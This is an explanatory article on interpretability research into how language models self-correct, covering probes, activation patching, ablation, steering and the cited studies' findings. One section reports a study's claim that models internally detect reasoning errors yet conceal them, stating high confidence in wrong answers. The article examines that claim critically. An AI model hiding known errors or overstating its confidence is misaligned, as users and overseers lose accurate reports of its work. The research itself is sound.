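# How Language Models Correct Themselves: Locating the Detector, the Evaluator and the Output Stage

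## What self-correction is and which parts of a model could carry it out

A large language model self-corrects when it revises its own output, during or after generation, without outside feedback. For example, a model that makes a calculation error may write "Wait, that's not right" and redo the step. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, want to know which components produce this behaviour and whether different components detect a problem, judge it and change the text.

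McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) recorded a clear instance of self-correction in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to explain how to calculate probability. While it wrote, they kept adding a direction associated with human body positions to its internal activity, a technique called steering. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and tried again, this time discussing probability. A separate language model, acting as judge, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The steering continued throughout, and the corrected answer included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

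In 7,892 runs without steering, the models in the study never restarted, so something in the network must have responded to the steering or to the off-topic text it produced. The network then made the word "Wait" more likely and returned the text to its original subject, probability. The transcript doesn't show whether one component did all this or several did, or whether "component" is the right word.

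### Noticing, announcing and fixing

Researchers use "self-correction" loosely. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the term covers everything from a model refining its answer alone to systems that consult search engines or run code. Refinement without outside help is usually called "intrinsic" self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that this is the more direct test of whether a model can recognise its own mistakes, because a gain that depends on external feedback does not show that it can. The 2024 survey also separates post-hoc correction, which revises a finished answer, from generation-time correction, which acts on intermediate steps.

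*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows models correcting errors within a single reply. In one problem, overtime pays 1.2 times the normal rate of $10. The experimenters had another model alter Llama 3.3 70B's half-written solution so that it used 1.5 and arrived at $15. Llama continued from there, pointed out that the problem gives 1.2, and recalculated the rate as $12. In other corrections, the right figure appeared later without any mention of the error. Often the error wasn't corrected. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama's success rate fell from 96.4% on unaltered solutions to 43.1% on altered ones.

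So the word hides at least three events. The model may notice a problem, announce it and fix it, and these can come apart.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, used separate prompts to measure how well models notice and fix their own errors on harder GSM8K problems. Shown its own wrong solutions, GPT-3.5 called 81.5% of them incorrect but repaired only 26.8% when asked to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku called 15 of its 148 wrong solutions incorrect (10.1%) and repaired 43 (29.1%), so at least 28 of the repairs were to solutions it had not flagged. A model asked to check its solution probably solves the problem again and sometimes gets it right. Both models are old, and Li ran the detection test only on wrong solutions, so it did not measure how often GPT-3.5 would call a correct one incorrect.

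A model can also announce a check without correcting anything. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested eight reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, on five mathematical benchmarks and examined what each model wrote between one candidate answer and the next. Over 90% of these "reflections" confirmed the earlier answer, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. This is partly because a correct first answer needs no correction. Still, the reflections made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

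When a model changes its answer, the new one is usually wrong too. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found that 53–94% of revisions were wrong across fourteen combinations of model, benchmark and method, some of which had several copies of a model debating each other. In the six self-correction runs, the range was 65–89%. However, the paper defines "detection" only as a changed answer, so this measure would include a change caused by a formatting accident and miss an error that the model registered but left uncorrected.

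### A scheme from control engineering

Control engineers have a vocabulary for machines that regulate themselves. In a heating system, for example, a thermometer measures the room's temperature, *y*. A controller compares *y* with the set temperature, *r*, and the difference, *e* = *r* − *y*, determines how far the boiler valve opens. As the room warms, the thermometer's reading changes and the loop repeats.

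This suggests three roles in a language model. A sensor, or detector, is a component whose activity depends on whether an error or disturbance is present. An evaluator turns such signals into a verdict, which can conflict with the answer already given. An actuator, or output stage, changes the text, either by emitting a restart phrase such as "Wait" or by altering the content that follows. For the probability answer, the detector's activity would rise when talk of body positions follows a question about probability, the evaluator would produce the verdict "this does not answer the question", and the output stage would act on that verdict.

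The evaluator is the least obvious of the three. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) draws on decision neuroscience to explain why a model would need a verdict separate from its answer. On a "first-order" account, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the answer, so it gives no independent grounds for rejecting that answer. A "second-order" account adds a partly independent evaluative signal, which the system needs in order to produce an answer and also judge it wrong.

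*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) explicitly applies the control loop to self-correction, but builds the loop around the model. GPT-4 generates an answer. An error detector checks whether five sampled solutions agree, asks the model how confident it is in each step, and has it check that each step follows from the last. A controller then writes a repair prompt suited to the type of error, and the model tries again. No part of the system is called an actuator, but the repair prompt comes closest. Removing the detector lowered accuracy on the paper's benchmark from 79.8% to 72.4%. This test was possible because the designers had written the detector as a separate procedure. Llama-3.3-70B has no such hand-written detector. Training adjusted its billions of weights together, and whether any part of it came to work as a sensor, evaluator or actuator is an empirical question. The analogy is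 also weaker for the set value, because a thermostat has a target number, while a model has at most a prompt that implies what a good answer would be.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, eighty of them in Llama-3.3-70B. Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds something to it:

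*new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output*

This running vector, called the residual stream, acts as shared memory because every later layer can read what an earlier layer adds.

The two added terms come from attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each layer has dozens of attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions into the current one. MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reviews research on arithmetic in which attention carried the relevant information forward, and MLP layers then computed the result and wrote it into the residual stream.

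After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, the program uses these to pick a token, and the computation repeats with that token added to the text. A restart therefore begins at an identifiable point, where the logit for "Wait" is high enough for the program to pick it. An actuator for the restart phrase would be whatever pushed the residual stream in the direction that the output matrix converts into a high logit for "Wait".

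### Two rival accounts

The three-role scheme could be wrong if the model is merely responding to the text it reads, including its own. Its training data contain many examples of writers catching their own mistakes, so "Wait" is a plausible next word after a paragraph on body positions under a question about probability, whoever wrote the paragraph. McKenzie and colleagues found good support for this explanation. When they gave an unsteered copy of Llama the off-topic openings as if they were its own, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. Changes in the word's frequency during training also support the explanation. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from successive training stages. "Wait" occurred about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the first stage and 4.03 times after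 the next, whose data included worked reasoning.

This account rules out a monitor of the model's internal state that could register the steering itself before an off-topic word appeared, but it allows a sensor that responds to errors in the text. In an ordinary run, every internal vector, including any trace of doubt at an earlier position, is a function of the tokens so far, so a fresh copy of the model given the same text would compute the same vectors. A model that corrects its own arithmetic therefore has only the text to go on. Some part of it must still respond differently to wrong text and right text, and that part would meet the definition of a sensor.

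The other rival hypothesis is that one distributed computation does everything. A single direction in the residual stream might rise with errors and also raise the logit of "Wait", without a separate evaluation step in between. Or hundreds of attention heads and MLP layers might each contribute a little while also doing many other things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the evidence so far favours decomposable structure, because researchers have isolated circuits, small subnetworks that perform a given task, in both toy and large models. But their examples are mostly narrow tasks, such as grammatical agreement or continuing a sequence, and success on those is weak evidence about a task as loosely defined as catching one's own mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues made restarts rarer in Llama by removing internal features, but did not claim to have found a clean monitoring circuit.

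The accounts make different predictions. If the roles are separate, disabling the evaluator should stop the restart but leave the sensor's response to the error intact. If one computation performs both roles, no intervention will disable one without disrupting the other. Researchers can test these predictions with ablation (disabling a component) and patching (copying a component's activity from one run into another).

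### Tools for reading the inside of a model

Before intervening on a model, researchers look for parts that might carry out self-correction, often using one of three tools for reading its internal activity. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier. The researcher collects residual-stream vectors from correct and incorrect answers, fits weights so that the weighted sum of a vector's entries is high for incorrect answers, and tests the probe on answers not used for fitting. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information in an easily readable form. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe is not part of the network.

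The logit lens multiplies the residual stream after a middle layer, *h*, by the model's output matrix, *W*. The result, *Wh*, gives the logits the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. By repeating this at each layer, a researcher can see where the logit for "Wait" starts to rise, which is a clue to where an output stage might lie. Middle layers may not encode information in the form that *W* can decode, so a variant called the tuned lens first applies a learned transformation to *h*.

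Individual neurons make poor units of analysis, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them:

*h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*, with nearly all the *f* equal to zero.

Each direction *d* is a feature, or latent, and *f* is how strongly it is active. Features are given labels, such as "body positions" for one of them. These labels often come from another language model and are unreliable for many features, so a feature with "error" in its label is only a candidate for a sensor.

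### Measuring detection

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well the score from a probe or feature separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen erroneous case scores higher than a randomly chosen error-free one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

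Visible behaviour does involve a threshold, because a model either writes "Wait" or does not. A model that wrote it after every sentence would catch every error and tell the reader nothing. Signal detection theory therefore uses two rates: hits, the share of erroneous cases that set off the alarm, and false alarms, the share of error-free cases that do. From these come two numbers,

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

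*c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity *d′* measures how well the alarm tells errors from correct steps, and zero means not at all. The criterion *c* measures reluctance: positive if the alarm stays silent too readily, negative if it goes off too readily.

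Kou and colleagues applied this analysis to the word "wait" in OLMo-3. They prepared pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and counted how often the word appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it followed 47.1% of the erroneous versions and 19.9% of the correct ones, so *d′* was 0.77 and *c* was 0.46. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%, so *d′* was 1.29 and *c* was 0.01. On the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, the increase in *d′* corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 0.71 to 0.82.

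The hit rate alone could not have separated two changes. The word became a better sign of an error, and the model also became more likely to write it in general. In terms of the scheme, a higher *d′* could come from a sharper sensor or from an evaluator that makes better use of the same signal, and we cannot tell which from behaviour. *d′* also measures only how well the model announces errors, and a model can register an error, and even repair it, without writing "wait".

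## How ablation and patching test what a component does

To find which components the output depends on, researchers alter activity inside the network while it runs and measure how the output changes. Neither behaviour nor probes can show this dependence.

### Copying activity between runs

Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the procedure into three runs:

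1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and favours "Paris". The program saves the activity of the components under study.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and favours "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the program overwrites one component's activity with the value from the clean run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered value.

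If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activity carried information about the landmark.

The labels "clean" and "corrupted" can be misleading in research on error detection. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had four small models judge whether short arithmetic solutions were valid. Their "clean" prompt contains the mistake, such as 5 + 8 = 16, because that prompt produces the behaviour being studied, the answer "invalid". The "corrupted" prompt has the right sum.

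The usual measure is a logit difference, here the logit of "invalid" minus the logit of "valid". Researchers put it on a common scale:

*recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. Recovery is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so copying this one component's activity moved the model three quarters of the way from its "valid" response to its "invalid" response. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

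Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other measures because it cancels out the effect of a component that raises both answers' logits equally. Probabilities can be misleading because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model may shrink the gap between the two logits. In the example above, damage that left the logits equal would score (0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25 without transferring any information about the error. Each logit is therefore worth checking separately.

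### Sufficiency and necessity

Patching can go in either direction. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run, called "denoising", tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activity into the clean run, called "noising", tests whether the original activity was necessary for the behaviour.

Restoring a component and breaking it can give sharply different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. Suppose a model writes "Wait" only when one component detects a wrong sum and another detects that the calculation is complete. Restoring either component alone does not bring "Wait" back, but breaking either one removes it. Now suppose that either of two checking heads can trigger "Wait". Restoring one head is enough to bring the word back, but breaking one changes nothing because the other still works. A null result from only one of these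 tests is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

Sufficiency also has a narrow meaning here, because the rest of the network is still running and a component in a late layer may only pass on what earlier layers computed. Several components in a chain could each score close to 1, so the scores don't measure each component's share of the effect.

### What to put in a component's place

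Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by disabling it. Later layers still read the residual stream, so the researcher has to choose a replacement for the component's output.

| Method | Replacement | What later layers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Everything the component adds, including its usual background level |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a reference set of prompts | Whatever varies across that set |
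| Resample ablation | The component's value on another prompt | Information specific to the current prompt, with another prompt's information in its place |

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) faced this choice in *Interpretability in the Wild*, when they studied how GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model from OpenAI, chooses a name to finish a sentence. In their example, the text mentions Mary and John going to a store, names John again as the one giving a drink, and breaks off where "Mary" should follow. Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. One name always occurs twice in sentences like the original, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which GPT-2 needs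 to solve the task.

The same problem arises in research on self-correction. If every solution in the reference set contains an error, an error detector's average activity still indicates an error, so mean ablation doesn't remove the signal. Researchers should compute the average from correct solutions.

Ablation can also do damage beyond removing information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, from "spoofing", in which the replacement value gives later layers misleading information or puts them in a state that never occurred in training. To separate the two, they searched for the replacement constant that did the least damage. For the median component on the GPT-2 task, this constant did 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation, 17.7% of that of resampling and 11.1% of that of zero ablation. So about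 89% of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the zeros rather than the missing information. Spoofing is a particular problem in studies of self-correction because a model might write "Wait" in response to the strange internal state that the ablation creates.

The replacement value also affects what counts as the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, illustrate this with a tiny hand-built transformer that calculates the fraction of preceding characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection appears essential, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection appears irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the model needs the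 positions but they don't vary between inputs. Likewise, zero ablation might stop a model from writing "Wait" by disrupting its ability to begin any sentence. Mean ablation over ordinary reasoning text would preserve more of that ability and come closer to testing why the model begins a particular sentence with "Wait".

### Following an effect along a path

Patching a head normally affects every later component that reads its output. Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes. For example, one later head can receive the altered output while every other component receives the original.

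Wang and colleagues used this technique to work backwards from GPT-2's output. They first found a few late heads, which they called Name Mover Heads, that directly affect the logits by attending to names and copying them. They then patched the paths into the part of these heads that determines where they attend, and found four S-Inhibition Heads, which turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name. Duplicate Token Heads, further back in the circuit, detect that a name has already appeared. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

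This circuit became a model for naming components by role, and its parts loosely resemble a sensor, an intermediate signal and an output stage. Beyond patching, Wang and colleagues checked that Name Movers copy by calculating what each head would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also used the circuit to design prompts that fool the model. When an extra sentence repeated Mary's name as well as John's, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

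Even this careful account has gaps. The circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside it was ablated, but Miller and colleagues obtained a median score well above 100% when they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads. Disabling all the Name Movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The task is also limited, since picking the name that occurs once is much narrower than noticing one's own mistake.

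Path patching can also test a complete hypothesis about the wiring. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, have the researcher list the paths that supposedly mediate an effect. The program then feeds all other paths values from a different input. If the list is complete, the output should not change. The score is

*proportion explained = 1 − (unexplained effect / total effect)*

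Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In a two-layer model, the standard account of how these heads work explained only 28.2% of their effect. When the account also included paths from nearby tokens to the induction heads through other heads, it explained 48.6%. A plausible account of how components connect can therefore miss more than half of their effect, even in a very small network.

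For self-correction, path patching is mainly useful for distinguishing mediation from amplification. Suppose heads A and B both affect the logit of "Wait". A might act entirely through B, or it might raise the logit directly while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish these arrangements. Patching only the direct path from A to the output can distinguish them, because that path matters only in the second arrangement.

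### Estimating many patches at once

Every patch requires its own run of the model, which becomes expensive. The models that Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined had up to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and up to 350,208 MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches together:

*estimated effect = ∇ₐM · (a′ − a)*

Here *a* is a component's activity in the current run, *a′* is the value that a patch would insert, and *M* is the output measure, such as a logit difference. The gradient ∇ₐ*M* gives the change in *M* for a small change in each entry of *a*. If the patch would raise a neuron's activity from 1 to 3 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Bertolazzi and colleagues used a version that scores the connections between components. This version needs only two forward passes and one backward pass,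 which computes the gradients.

The formula assumes that the output changes linearly from *a* to *a′*. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the formula's error to later layers that respond nonlinearly. Attribution patching is therefore best for shortlisting components, which researchers can then test with real patches.

### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to the residual stream:

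*h′ = h + αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the steering. The direction may be a sparse autoencoder feature or the difference between the model's average activity on two sets of text, such as solutions with and without errors. Unlike patching, steering does not require a matching run to copy from, and the researcher can vary its strength. An effect that grows smoothly with *α* is more convincing than one that appears at only a single setting, and a very large *α* may stop the model from working normally.

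McKenzie and colleagues used steering to push Llama off topic, but steering can also activate a suspected part of the correction mechanism. In a similar experiment, Bertolazzi and colleagues took activity from later layers, where their models had computed the sum, and added it to the residual stream in earlier layers. The models became much better at detecting errors. This shows that the earlier layers can use the information when they receive it, but it doesn't show that they normally receive it.

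Steering thus tests what a direction can do. To test whether the model relies on it, researchers can remove it. If *v* has length 1, the formula is

*h′ = h − (h · v)v*

which leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged.

### What each role demands

A sensor must respond to errors, not just to difficulty. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, so a probe that separates a model's wrong answers from its right ones may only be detecting which problems are hard. A test can rule this out by keeping the problem the same and varying only whether the working is correct, as Kou and colleagues did with their pairs of partial solutions.

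Matched pairs alone can't distinguish a component that detects errors from one that only encodes the number 16, because the activity of both will differ between 5 + 8 = 16 and 5 + 8 = 13. Copying the number component's activity from the wrong solution into the correct one could even make the model answer "invalid", since later layers would then receive a wrong sum. An error detector should respond to 16 after 5 + 8 but not after 8 + 8.

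An evaluator must be able to contradict the model's answer. Low confidence and a negative verdict often go together, so a component that only tracks confidence could look like an evaluator in most cases. Researchers can distinguish the two when the model rejects an answer it gave confidently or accepts one it gave hesitantly. Patching can create such mismatches between confidence and verdict. The researcher leaves the written answer unchanged and inserts the component's activity from a run in which the model rejected its answer. If the component is an evaluator, the verdict should reverse. If the patch also changes how the model would solve the problem from scratch, the component may be part of the calculation itself.

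An actuator must change the output when researchers steer it directly. If it controls the restart phrase, steering it halfway through a correct solution should make "Wait" more likely. If it controls the content, steering it should change the text that follows, for example by bringing an off-topic answer back to its subject.

Driving a sensor would also produce "Wait" if the rest of the chain works, so this test alone can't distinguish a sensor from an actuator. Disabling one while driving the other separates their roles. Driving the actuator should still produce "Wait" when the sensor is disabled, but driving the sensor should not produce it when the actuator is disabled.

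If one component acts through another, blocking the later one must cancel the effect of the earlier one. Suppose that steering a sensor raises the logit of "Wait", relative to that of the next best word, from −4 to −1. The researcher repeats the steering but holds the evaluator's output at its value from before the steering, and the relative logit rises only to −3.5. The evaluator's response therefore accounted for 2.5 of the original increase of 3. If the increase had stayed at 3, the supposed evaluator would have been responding to the same errors without contributing to the effect. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) calls this kind of intervention "clamping" and notes that patching one component at a time generally doesn't supply the comparison between steering with and without the later component held fixed.

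### Controls

Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so a researcher needs to compare the harm from removing a chosen component with the harm from random removals. The 2025 study *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* selected the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical contrast and replaced their activity with an average. Accuracy on other sentences fell by 7.88%, but it also fell by 5.82% when random units were used, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of a grammar mechanism.

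Oskin (2026) reports in *Through the Looking Glass* that, in a model built like GPT-2 small, an average of eight components at one position could produce the model's prediction with all the other components there set to zero. Eight components chosen at random never did so in 115 attempts.

The random components must be comparable to the chosen ones. Li and Subramani matched theirs in number and type, so a set with ten MLP blocks was compared with a random set that also had ten. Random sparse autoencoder features should also be about as active as the chosen ones. Most features are zero on any given token, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so almost any set of active features would look special next to an unmatched random set.

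A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, and measured how much more performance on a task fell when they removed its own circuit than when they removed another task's. For circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding them and 5.4 with another. For circuits of individual neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. Anyone who claims to have found "the self-correction heads" therefore needs to show that removing them spares other abilities.

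An ablation can also make a model write "Wait" and restart less often even if it doesn't remove a component specific to self-correction. It may leave the model unable to write coherent sentences, or it may prevent the mistakes that the model would have corrected. Researchers should therefore check accuracy and fluency on ordinary prompts, and count restarts as a share of the attempts that went wrong.

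Finally, researchers should choose components on one set of prompts and test them on another, since some components will stand out by chance. Li and Subramani selected circuits on 1,000 examples of each task and tested them on 200 others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends holding back whole families of prompts for testing and running control patches that copy unrelated states. To hold back a family of prompts, researchers could choose a suspected error sensor on addition problems and test it on word problems with different phrasing, where a component that had only learned the template would fail.

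## Reading error signals in hidden states

Researchers can often tell that a model's answer is wrong from its hidden states, the residual-stream vectors at each layer. This signal could come from a detector inside the model, but it contributes to self-correction only if later parts of the model use it.

### Arithmetic errors

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, sums such as 327 + 471. They recorded its hidden state at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. From this state, some probes predicted the hundreds digit that Gemma was about to write, and others predicted the correct one. In the last layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time, although Gemma got about half of the sums wrong.

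A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed. The digits lie roughly on a circle, so a probe that reads an angle did much better:

*θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h)*, *digit = 10θ / 2π*

Here *h* is the hidden state, and the weights *w₁* and *w₂* define the plane that contains the circle. The probes were probably not just doing the addition themselves, because other probes could read the numbers being added almost perfectly by layer 5, but the sum became readable only much later.

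Sun and colleagues detected errors by flagging sums where the two predictions differed. This and similar detectors were mostly over 90% accurate. On steps from GSM8K word problems, detectors reached 80–90% accuracy in the late layers. Detectors trained only on bare sums did almost as well on these steps, at about 85%, so Gemma seems to encode numbers similarly in both settings.

However, the experiment doesn't show that Gemma compared the two digits. Gemma's hidden state contained both the right digit and the one it was about to write, but the researchers' program made the comparison. A single classifier trained directly to predict errors also worked, but it could have made the comparison in a layer of its own.

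Sun and colleagues then used a detector to prompt corrections. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, 178 of which were wrong. After each flagged step, the program added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and asked Gemma to redo it. With the best wording, Gemma fixed 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. It repeated the other errors or made new ones, even though the message had correctly flagged those steps.

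### Hidden error awareness

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, extended this approach to whole solutions. They had models solve competition mathematics problems in numbered steps, took the hidden state at the last token of each solution, and fitted a linear probe:

*p(error) = σ(w · h + b)*

The function *σ* converts any number into a probability. The probe was trained on 100 problems and tested on 200 others. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95. Sampling five solutions and checking whether they agreed gave 0.82, and asking the model how confident it was gave 0.67.

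Qwen rarely reported low confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average stated confidence was 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. In a problem about how much milk 52 cows give in a week, it multiplied the daily total by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence 5. The probe put the probability of an error at 0.93.

The signal also appeared as early as the first step of a solution, where the probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own reasoning errors internally and conceal them.

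The 0.95 is not typical of the nine models Yuan and colleagues tested, which have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.98, with five above 0.9. But these scores come from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, and the researchers also used them to choose which layer to use, which tends to inflate them. They report results on new problems for only five models, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.96, and only Qwen2.5-3B exceeds 0.9. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 0.92 to 0.72.

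The comparison with the text classifier is also weaker evidence than it appears. The first-step AUROC of 0.79 is based on 89 solutions, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.84. The hidden state at the end of the first step contains information about the problem, which the text classifier was not given, so the probe may be detecting the problem's difficulty rather than a mistake.

To check whether the probe was only detecting problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. Across four models, the difference was between 0.13 and 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to AUROCs of only about 0.54 to 0.69. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model,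 right solutions scored slightly higher than wrong ones, though only 14 problems had both. The probe therefore seems to detect something about the particular solution in some models, but much of its reported performance may come from telling hard problems from easy ones.

A better text classifier can also remove most of the hidden-state probe's advantage. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and where the final answer appeared, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was therefore 0.03–0.04, compared with 0.20 in Yuan and colleagues' study, which used different models.

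A sensor that prompts "Wait" at the right moment must also register where the reasoning went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues sampled many continuations from points along each wrong solution and looked for the step after which the model almost never recovered. They then trained probes on the 4-billion-parameter model's hidden states to find this step. In ten runs, no single probe beat a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the solution. Averaging five probes beat the rule in one of two training set-ups, so the hidden states may contain some information about where the reasoning went wrong. The target was also noisy, because each estimate used only 4 to 16 continuations.

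The ordinary correctness probe also did worst on the errors that matter most here, missing 81% of the solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable in the larger model, compared with 47% of those that remained recoverable throughout. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also reports that, in another Qwen3 model, whether a chain of reasoning contained an error was much easier to decode than which step was wrong.

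### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues next tested whether the error signal could improve a model's answers. They steered the model away from the error direction, used the probe to choose among several solutions, asked the model to revise its answers, and patched in hidden states from correct solutions. The patching tests used only problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others.

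| Intervention | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steer away from the error direction | 0.53 → 0.47 to 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Choose the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 | 0.62 (random choice 0.56, majority vote 0.75) | 0.70 (random choice 0.72, majority vote 0.75) |
| Ask for a revision every time | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.67 |
| Ask for a revision only when the answer is wrong | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
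| Replace hidden states with those from a correct solution | 0.65 → 0.35 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Average the two sets of hidden states | 0.65 → 0.00 | 0.33 → 0.07 |
| Subtract the error direction on the patching problems | 0.65 → 0.61 to 0.65 | 0.33 → 0.47 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. They think reasoning quality depends on a computation spread across many layers, so no single direction can redirect it.

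The thermometer analogy points to a problem with these tests. If someone forced the thermometer in a heating system to read 20°C in a cold room, the heating would switch off. Similarly, if the error direction is part of a working sensor, subtracting it should hide mistakes from the rest of the model, so the model would correct itself less often and there would be no reason to expect better answers. To find out whether the model uses the signal, researchers need to remove it and measure how often the model rejects its wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy instead, but *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* measured error detection and found that a signal stored just after an answer was enough to restore detection.

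Two of the four attempts don't test causality. One used the probe to choose among finished solutions, which changes nothing inside the model. Its poor choices show that it can't reliably rank solutions to the same problem. This again suggests that the probe mostly detects how difficult a problem is. The other attempt asked the model to revise its answers, which tests its ability to repair its work. Even when the program requested revisions only for wrong answers, accuracy rose by just one percentage point, so better error detection would hardly have helped.

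Steering does change the model's internal activity, but its formula makes the result hard to interpret:

*h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ*

where *ŵ* is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. This multiplies the hidden state's component along *ŵ* by 1 − *α*, so at *α* = 8, the strongest setting, the component becomes seven times as large and changes sign, whatever its original sign. Strong steering could therefore push some correct solutions towards "error" while pushing wrong ones away from it.

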